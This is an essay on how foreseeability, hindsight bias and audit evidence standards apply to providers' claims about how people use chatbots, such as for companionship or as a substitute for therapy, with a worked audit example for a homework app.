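In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) points out that liability often depends on whether a developer could reasonably foresee a harm. He finds it hard to name anything that the developer of human-level AI could not reasonably foresee, because intelligence is involved in everything people do, whereas they can misuse a railway in only so many ways. If he is right, excluding a few eccentric uses does not make foreseeability a limit on the developer's duties, and the developer could be answerable for almost anything its customers do.

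Ball imagines a world of apelike humans in which someone finds a spring whose water gives people full human intelligence, and starts selling the water. Making the seller liable for everything people did with their intelligence would soon end the business. He also compares AI to telephones and electricity. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company for it, and lawmakers address such harms through statutes and regulation instead.

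Verfassungsblog (2023) made a related objection to a draft of the AI Act. A large model may have a thousand uses, and at least one will practically always be high-risk, so the draft would have required its provider to manage the risks of all of them. The objection becomes stronger as models improve. *Operational Agency* proposes using an AI system's own ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what was foreseeable, and a more capable model could perhaps predict even obscure uses.

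A possible use isn't necessarily a predictable one. With a billion users, many strange things will happen, as Ball could reply, but a provider can still rank uses by the evidence for them. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, accept that such models "typically have many reasonably foreseeable uses". They recommend estimating the likelihood and size of each impact from expected use, past use of similar AI systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Companionship would rank near the top and bees near the bottom. A provider can use the ranking to decide where to start, but not how far down the list to go.

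Severity can help a provider decide when to stop adding precautions for a use. The provider can stop once the burden of the next precaution would outweigh the harm it prevents. But considering severity can also lengthen the list of foreseeable uses, because someone can imagine a catastrophic misuse of almost any skill. For most uses, the provider should therefore multiply severity by a probability supported by some evidence. This is harder for catastrophic risks, because there may be no evidence until the catastrophe happens. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks even if they can't yet measure them.

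I find a third reply more persuasive, that a provider's duty to look for uses can be much wider than its duty to prevent harm from them.

IEC 62366-1 contains a version of this distinction. Manufacturers can use its process to identify the risks of abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce them.

Hand's formula also supports separating the duty to look from the duty to prevent. Looking takes little effort with a tool like Anthropic's Clio, so the duty to look can be broad. Prevention can be burdensome and can take something valuable away from people who use a chatbot for company without harm, so the duty to prevent should depend on what the provider finds. A provider that looks and finds the beekeeper, for example, has met its duty.

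The breadth of a model's uses is a reason to look for them early. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* argues that providers need incentives to think about safety from the outset, because flaws in a general model can spread to many applications. Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already recognise that they should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the other software into which a model may be integrated. However, looking for uses can intrude on users' privacy and produce findings that opponents can quote against the company.

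Ball's analogies also fit companionship poorly. He is mainly concerned with customers who misuse AI to harm other people. When a lonely user becomes dependent on a chatbot, the model has written half of the conversation, whereas a phone company doesn't write what its callers hear. Ball proposes letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies in return for protection from liability for misuse by others, but those bodies would still have to decide which misuses a careful developer should prepare for.

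He is right, however, that foreseeability excludes few common uses of a general assistant. Most limits on liability have to depend on other questions, such as whether the product was defective and whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented the injury. Those limits are uncertain too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

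### Judging after the harm

People who judge foreseeability usually know what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how much this knowledge affects their judgment by playing 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood unless the city paid an operator to raise the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. Under Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

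One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The others heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery. Only 24% of the first group (6 of 25) would have hired the operator, but 57% of the others (29 of 51) held the city responsible for not hiring one. The judge warned roughly half of the trial group about hindsight and told them to consider how events could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of those who heard it held the city responsible, compared with 58% of those who did not.

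The students decided alone rather than as a jury, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but hindsight bias is well established. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, cites two reviews of the bias that cover 122 and 95 studies.

The same bias could easily affect a chatbot case. Someone who knows about the later lawsuits may read the remarks of GPT-4o's early testers as an obvious warning, although they seemed benign to OpenAI at the time.

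The main safeguard against hindsight is to judge the provider only on evidence that it had, or could reasonably have obtained, by the relevant date. Warning readers about hindsight may not be enough, so someone should assemble a dated file that excludes later evidence, and preferably give it to a reader who doesn't know the outcome. If a provider runs a 2026 classifier on conversations from 2024, the results show what people were doing in 2024. They help show that the use was foreseeable in 2024 only if the provider had a practical way to discover it then.

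A reader who already knows the outcome may still be able to partly correct for that knowledge. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people lowered their probability estimates when they were told to judge first in hindsight and then in foresight. It may also help to ask separately whether the harm was bound to happen and whether anyone could have foreseen it. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* treats these as separate impressions, either of which can occur without the other.

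An outcome can still be legitimate evidence of how likely it was. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, its weight depends on how much better one side's account predicts it than the other's. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users. The provider says a careful company would have expected one serious injury a year, and the plaintiff says 100. The chance of at least one injury in a year is about 63% on the provider's account and almost 100% on the plaintiff's, so knowing only that at least one occurred favours the plaintiff by a factor of just 1.6. Ninety injuries would practically rule out the provider's figure, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the company could have known the true rate in advance.

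### Combining sources that share a weakness

Several sources that agree can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that people commonly use a certain chatbot for companionship. She then reads a report of such use, which she thinks is four times as likely to appear if the use is common as if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to 50%. Three independent reports of the same quality would raise it to 94%. If two of the three only repeat the first, her estimate should stay at 50%.

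Most sources are neither copies nor fully independent. For n numerical estimates with errors of similar size, the equivalent number of independent estimates is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.8, three estimates are worth about 1.15 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.25. Nobody has measured ρ for evidence about chatbots, but the formula shows how little a reviewer gains by collecting more sources of the same kind.

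One can find shared weaknesses by asking what single mistake could have produced all the findings. The *Harvard Business Review* ranking and Dai and colleagues' Reddit study both depend on who chooses to post. Incident databases rely on news reports, which lawsuits often prompt. The eight states' complaints against OpenAI share much of their text. OpenAI and Anthropic studied different products, but both used language models to label conversations. If such models tend to mistake friendly small talk for emotional need, both companies will overcount.

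A reviewer should count sources with the same weakness as roughly one source, then look for evidence without that weakness. They can check an impression from forums against a random-sample survey, which also reaches people who never post, and check a survey against logs, which don't depend on memory or honesty. The case that companionship is a reasonably foreseeable use is strong partly because forums, surveys and logs have different weaknesses but all contain evidence of it.

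The evidence does not establish therapy substitution as a reasonably foreseeable use, because neither the logs nor the surveys show what users would have done without the chatbot. A few dozen careful interviews could begin to provide that information, but more log studies would not.

Repeated reports can help show that a provider had notice of a use, even if they all come from one source. If three newspapers copy the same story about a teenager's attachment to a chatbot, the story is no more likely to be true, but the provider is more likely to have read it.

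## What evidence auditors should demand

A provider that says people don't use its chatbot in place of therapy asks others to rely on a claim they can't check. Company accounts raise the same problem, and financial auditors have spent decades working out rules for how much evidence is enough. Nobody has written comparable rules for claims about how people use AI, although a few governments have begun to require or prepare for audits of the largest developers.

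### Borrowing from financial auditing

Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, an auditor needs evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. According to ciferi, an online guide to auditing standards, sufficiency concerns quantity and appropriateness concerns quality. Good evidence is relevant to the claim and reliable. An auditor may need less evidence if its quality is high, but a large amount can't make up for poor quality. For example, an auditor could learn almost nothing about whether teenagers confide in a chatbot from five million messages that adults sent it at work.

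Relying on evidence from the audited company is a well-known weakness in audits. ciferi reports that in January 2025 the Dutch regulator AFM criticised 23 of 32 audits because the auditors hadn't adapted their procedures to the specific risks. The main reason was that they relied on the company's own data and staff's answers without corroborating them. An auditor of chatbot use would face the same temptation, because OpenAI and Anthropic hold the best data on ChatGPT and Claude. *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (IAASB, 2026), a proposal from the board that writes the international auditing standards, would set stricter requirements for judging whether evidence is relevant and reliable. It is open for comment until 15 December.

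Auditors also distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to say that, in their opinion, the claim is right.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea into four levels of audit for AI companies. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At the second, they spend months interviewing staff, checking internal records and repeating some of the company's tests. The top two levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, and weren't feasible when the paper came out in January 2026.

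The wording of limited assurance can mislead when the claim is that a use is absent. "We found no evidence of therapy use" sounds like "there is no therapy use", even if the auditors only spent three weeks reading what the company gave them. An audit at the first level could support a claim that people do use a chatbot for therapy, since a few well-checked cases would be enough, but a claim that they don't should require an audit at the second level or higher.

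### What the European standards cover

Auditors also need criteria, which in Europe are supposed to come from harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. By October 2026 the Act had only one such standard, according to the European Parliament's research service. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

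That one standard, EN 18286, concerns quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it applies to AI system providers in any sector, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it enters into force. An auditor can use a quality management standard to check whether a provider has procedures and follows them, but a provider with excellent procedures could still reach the wrong conclusion about therapy use.

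The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is more relevant. It repeats the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse and adds, in two notes, that foreseeable behaviour includes that of "all types of relevant users" and that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Under the first note, the maker of a homework app would probably have to consider more than its most diligent pupils. The draft also makes foreseeable misuse a separate step in identifying risks and has providers keep a risk management file, which would be a natural place for evidence about use.

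The step on misuse takes up less than a page. The draft also defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", which suits claims that a use exists much better than claims that it doesn't. A provider that had never looked for therapy use could truthfully report that it had no objective evidence of any.

The final version of the standard should state what search a provider must make before it treats a misuse as unforeseeable. There may still be time to add this. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) reports that the drafters sent a version to the Commission before opening it to public comment. The German consultation, announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran until 11 November.

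### Auditing use or capability

Most American proposals for AI audits concern what models can do. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The auditor checks compliance with the Act, which mostly concerns catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and serious safety incidents (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). An auditor could therefore approve a company that had never checked whether lonely people use its chatbot.

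California has created a system for audits but has not yet decided what they must examine. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed two laws in September. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars unregistered auditors. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

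Children's safety proposals come closer to auditing use. PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules* mentions a ballot initiative that would have required independent audits of AI tools aimed at young people. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 1119 describes yearly assessments of the risks that companion chatbots pose to children, covering both how a chatbot is designed and how it operates. However, the operator would carry out these assessments itself. AB 1064, which the governor vetoed, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, according to the California State Assembly. Despite the word "foreseeably", this is mostly a test of what the chatbot can do.

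Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine. They say that California's and New York's laws on advanced models don't cover such risks, and that the EU's Code of Practice and companies' own policies cover them only in part. But the tests they list are mostly red-teaming and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so an auditor who used those tests would still need a way to find out what users do.

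| Proposal | What it examines | Use or capability |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Compliance with a law mainly about catastrophic risk | Mostly capability |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on standards still to come | Undecided |
| California SB 1119 | Risks of companion chatbots to children | Use and design |
| Brundage and colleagues | Companies' claims and practices, including on emotional dependence | Both, but with few methods for measuring use |
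| Barrett and colleagues | Whether developers identify foreseeable uses and record their decisions | Both |

The emphasis on capability is understandable, because a tester can measure a capability before release but has to wait until after release to see how customers use the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse AI systems in different settings. This difficulty is a good reason to audit use again after release, but not to leave use out of the audit.

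### An evidence file for one claim

Suppose the start-up that makes the homework app claims that serving as a substitute for therapy is not a foreseeable use of its product. No published standard lists the evidence the start-up should provide. The file below combines methods and recommendations from chatbot research and from auditing.

| Item | Source of the idea | An auditor should refuse it if |
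|---|---|---|
| A list of possible uses, fixed before anyone sees the results | Barrett and colleagues, who recommend identifying foreseeable uses and misuses | The provider removed uses after looking at its logs |
| A search for uses not on the list | Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by content | The search drops small groups of conversations without recording how many |
| A sampling plan | OpenAI's ChatGPT study, which described its sampling and exclusions | It leaves out the people the claim is about, or the provider changed it after seeing results |
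| Validation of the classifier by outside labellers | Anthropic's comparison of Claude's labels with human ones, with outsiders in place of staff | The labellers saw the classifier's answers first, or had too few true cases to judge |
| Results by user and by message | OpenAI's estimates of signs of psychosis and mania, which used both units | The provider reports only the unit that gives the smaller figure |
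| An independent survey | The random-sample surveys by Pew and KFF | The provider chose the wording, or recruited only satisfied customers |
| Test results | *SAFE-Teen* and other tests with simulated users | The provider offers good scores as proof that the use is rare |
| Complaints, with dates and original wording | Public incident databases and the attorneys general's letters | The provider supplies only totals, or leaves out a support channel |
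| Reasons for rejecting contrary evidence | Barrett and colleagues, who recommend recording options and reasons | The same reasons would also exclude evidence that the provider relies on |

The auditor should first ask the start-up to make its claim specific. The start-up could instead claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its pupils used the current app for therapy-like help in December 2026, and that neither the app's design nor experience with similar products gave reason to expect more. The auditor can test the first part against the logs, while the second part addresses foreseeability.

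If the app has 200,000 pupils a month, the limit is 20. The auditor draws 40,000 pupils at random and runs a classifier on everything they wrote that month, since a single conversation from each would miss many who confide in the app only occasionally. The auditor also plants 100 invented therapy-like conversations in the data to see how many the classifier finds. If it finds 80, and no real pupil in the sample turns out to have used the app this way, the upper limit on the share of pupils who do is just below 1 in 10,000.

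Now suppose the classifier flags 212 pupils and outside labellers agree that 12 of them sought therapy-like help. After correcting for cases the classifier misses, the auditor estimates about 75 pupils in the whole app, or between 40 and 130 allowing for chance in the sample, so the factual half of the claim fails. If the auditor had skipped the human check, the start-up might have faced an estimate of more than 1,000 pupils, so careful validation can also protect a provider.

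The start-up may object that the 12 pupils were only worried about exams. That could be a good reason for rejecting a case, but the start-up should put it in a written rule and have labellers who don't know what it hopes to find apply that rule. The start-up may also argue, correctly, that the logs don't show whether any of the 12 would otherwise have seen a professional, so neither it nor the auditor can use them to establish whether the pupils replaced therapy.

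A survey can't measure a use this rare, because a sample of 1,000 pupils would probably include none of the 75. But a survey can still reveal a large mistake in the log study. If 3% of pupils told an independent researcher that they use this app when they feel unable to cope, the auditor should suspect that the classifier doesn't recognise how teenagers describe distress.

Even if the logs contained no cases, the app's design or the history of similar products could show that the claim about foreseeability is wrong. For example, if tests with simulated pupils show that the tutor makes algebra conversations personal, a first month without cases is weak evidence about the second. The start-up would do better to report that therapy-like use appears rare and explain how the tutor responds when it happens.

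### Who should carry the burden of proof

In an audit, the provider should have to prove its claim, because it is asking other people to rely on that claim and holds most of the evidence. In a lawsuit, the person who was harmed usually has to prove their case. Barrett and colleagues recommend that an organisation take responsibility for assessing risks when it has substantially better access to information than others in the supply chain. For the homework app, most of that responsibility falls on the start-up, but OpenAI should tell it what is already known about how pupils use the underlying model.

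Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines is a partial precedent because its default also counts against the provider. A provider can change that default with consistent documents, but a claim about what people do needs evidence of behaviour.

Providers can't prove a negative for every use someone might imagine, and they shouldn't have to investigate uses that nobody has a reason to expect. An auditor can therefore divide the burden of proof. Someone first has to give a concrete reason to expect the use, such as a few credible complaints, a similar product's history or a design feature that encourages it. The provider then has to show why that reason doesn't apply. Therapy substitution easily meets the first requirement for most chatbots that talk freely with the public.

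Claims that a use is absent also need more evidence because a sample can easily miss a rare use. Suppose that a use, if it exists, involves 1 in 1,000 users, and a classifier catches 80% of cases. An auditor who checks 500 random users has a 67% chance of finding nothing even if the use exists. Finding nothing is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the use is absent as if it is present.

Finding one verified case is far more informative than finding none. If the use exists, the auditor has a 33% chance of finding a case. If labelling mistakes would produce a false case only 1% of the time, such a finding is 33 times as likely when the use is real as when it is not. A search that finds nothing would have to cover about 4,400 users, nearly nine times as many, to be equally strong evidence that the use is absent.

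The consequences of a mistake also differ. If an auditor wrongly accepts that nobody uses the homework app in place of therapy, the app may be unprepared for a pupil in crisis. The opposite mistake may lead the start-up to spend money on safer replies that few pupils need, and may make some harmless conversations more awkward. This difference matters little for a rare and harmless use, so the auditor could accept a much smaller search. A provider's critics also need evidence if they claim that a use is common or harmful.

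### Private conversations and trade secrets

Outside labellers have to read conversations to validate a classifier, and people who confided in a chatbot may never have agreed to that. To limit the intrusion, the auditor could run the classifier inside the provider's systems, take out only totals, and have the labellers read only invented conversations and those of users who had consented. That sample would be skewed, because people with the most private conversations are the least likely to consent. The problem is worse for children if a parent has to agree, since pupils who confide about trouble at home may be the ones left out.

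Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an outsider run evaluations while protecting both sides' information, though so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Such software may help auditors, but until it works at scale, a provider could let a few vetted auditors read a limited sample on its premises, with identifying details removed.

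Trade secrets are an easier problem. Companies negotiating a merger already let a "clean team" study confidential information in an isolated digital environment, and keep its members away from decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Much of the evidence an auditor of use needs, such as conversation counts and dated complaints, is also less sensitive than a model's weights. The auditor can give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publish a shorter version. This version should always include the definition of the use, the sample size and what the auditor couldn't examine, because readers can't interpret the conclusion without them.

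### Providers that avoid looking

Some providers may prefer not to know how people use their models, because a study of use can become evidence against them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite the auditing standard ISA 705. That standard is somewhat milder than their proposal suggests, since auditors who can't obtain the evidence they need normally qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Either response is enough when a provider claims that a use doesn't occur, if the provider carries the burden of proof. The auditor only has to report that the start-up hasn't supported its claim that people don't use the app for therapy, and doesn't have to infer that they do.

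Auditors should also ask who at the company was responsible for looking for unintended uses and what data they requested. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to give the people responsible adequate resources, including access to information. This requirement covers only systemic risk, but auditors can apply the same idea to unintended uses. If an employee proposed a log study and a manager rejected it, the company can't easily claim that it never thought of the question.

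A provider may have a legitimate reason not to examine customers' conversations, such as a promise not to retain them. The auditor should then rely more on surveys and complaints, and accept a weaker conclusion. The provider shouldn't have to break a privacy promise to pass an audit, but the promise doesn't prove that nobody uses the model in a particular way.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

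A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but the auditor may still hope for more work next year. The Transparency Coalition points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books, so auditors have a strong reason to protect their reputations. But this protection is limited, since the danger of collapse didn't stop Arthur Andersen.

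Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and avoiding heavy dependence on one client. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to independence. AI auditors may find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few large developers. For their third assurance level, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

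A fund for audits of use could collect fees from all large providers and assign the auditors. It could also pay for one shared annual survey of chatbot users, which would be cheaper than separate surveys and harder for any one company to influence. OpenAI has accepted outside review in principle. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports a plan for mandatory third-party safety reviews.

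### Small companies

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that one at their second level would cost about $1 million or more. Few start-ups could pay that much. An audit of one use should cost much less than an audit of a whole company because it needs no tests of hacking or weapons capabilities, but nobody appears to have published a price for a single-use audit.

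A small company can make its search cheaper by checking every user. With 2,000 users, it can run a classifier on all their conversations in a month and have someone review every conversation it flags. It can also use published studies of similar products as precedents and ask its model's provider for evidence it can't collect itself. But its own results are weak evidence of how a much larger future group of users will behave.

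It is usually cheapest for a developer to accept that a use will occur rather than claim that it won't. A start-up that accepts that some customers will talk to its app about their panic attacks can spend its money on making the app respond safely. An auditor then needs to check only that those responses work, which is a much smaller task than showing that nobody needs them. This approach suits therapy-like conversations in most small chatbots, but not uses that require expensive precautions.

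### Models that leave no logs

A developer who has no usage logs for a downloadable model can still look at how people discuss it, which modified versions they share, and what they use it for on hosting services that publish data. Versions trained for romantic role-play are good evidence that some people want companionship from the model, though download counts don't show how many people use them.

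These sources can show that people use a model in a certain way, but they can't support a strong claim that nobody does. The people who run a model privately may be the ones who don't want to discuss what they do with it. An auditor should therefore refuse to give reasonable assurance that people don't use a downloadable model for companionship. The developer could instead commission a survey of people who run models at home and state that the true share of use for companionship is unknown.

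Treating this uncertainty as misconduct would be unfair, because publishing a model also lets outsiders study it. But the developer knows it won't be able to monitor use after release, so it has more reason to search for foreseeable uses beforehand.

### When to assess again

An audit's conclusion applies to a product at a particular time. Brundage and colleagues warn that it can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that each finding state the conditions it depends on. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a similar concern, that systems are changing faster than the methods used to evaluate them. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would therefore be a sensible minimum, but not enough by itself.

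The provider should do a new assessment when a new feature could change why people use the product. Voice and long-term memory could clearly lead people to use it for companionship, while a better spreadsheet tool probably wouldn't. A new model can matter as much as a new feature if it is warmer or more talkative. For small changes, the provider could repeat the tests with simulated users and return to the full file only if the results differ.

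Auditors should also reopen the question when a new group of users arrives. If the homework app opens to adults returning to education, evidence about 14-year-olds won't show what the adults will do. The same is true when a provider enters a country where therapy is harder to obtain, or adds a language in which nobody has validated the classifier. New marketing can bring in a new group without any change to the software, so auditors should ask to see new advertisements.

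Trends are harder to turn into a rule because small numbers fluctuate. If one monthly sample contains 10 verified cases of therapy-like use and the next contains 20, chance alone would produce a difference that large just under 10% of the time. A provider could agree in advance to collect a larger sample after one such rise and to begin a new assessment after two in a row. It should keep the classifier fixed throughout, or run the old and new versions side by side, so that a software update isn't mistaken for a change in how people use the model.

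A credible report of a death or serious injury should trigger an immediate review, without waiting for a trend. So should a competitor's discovery that people use a similar product in an unexpected way. The review can be short if the existing file already covers the use. If it doesn't, the auditor should withdraw the earlier conclusion until the provider has investigated the use.
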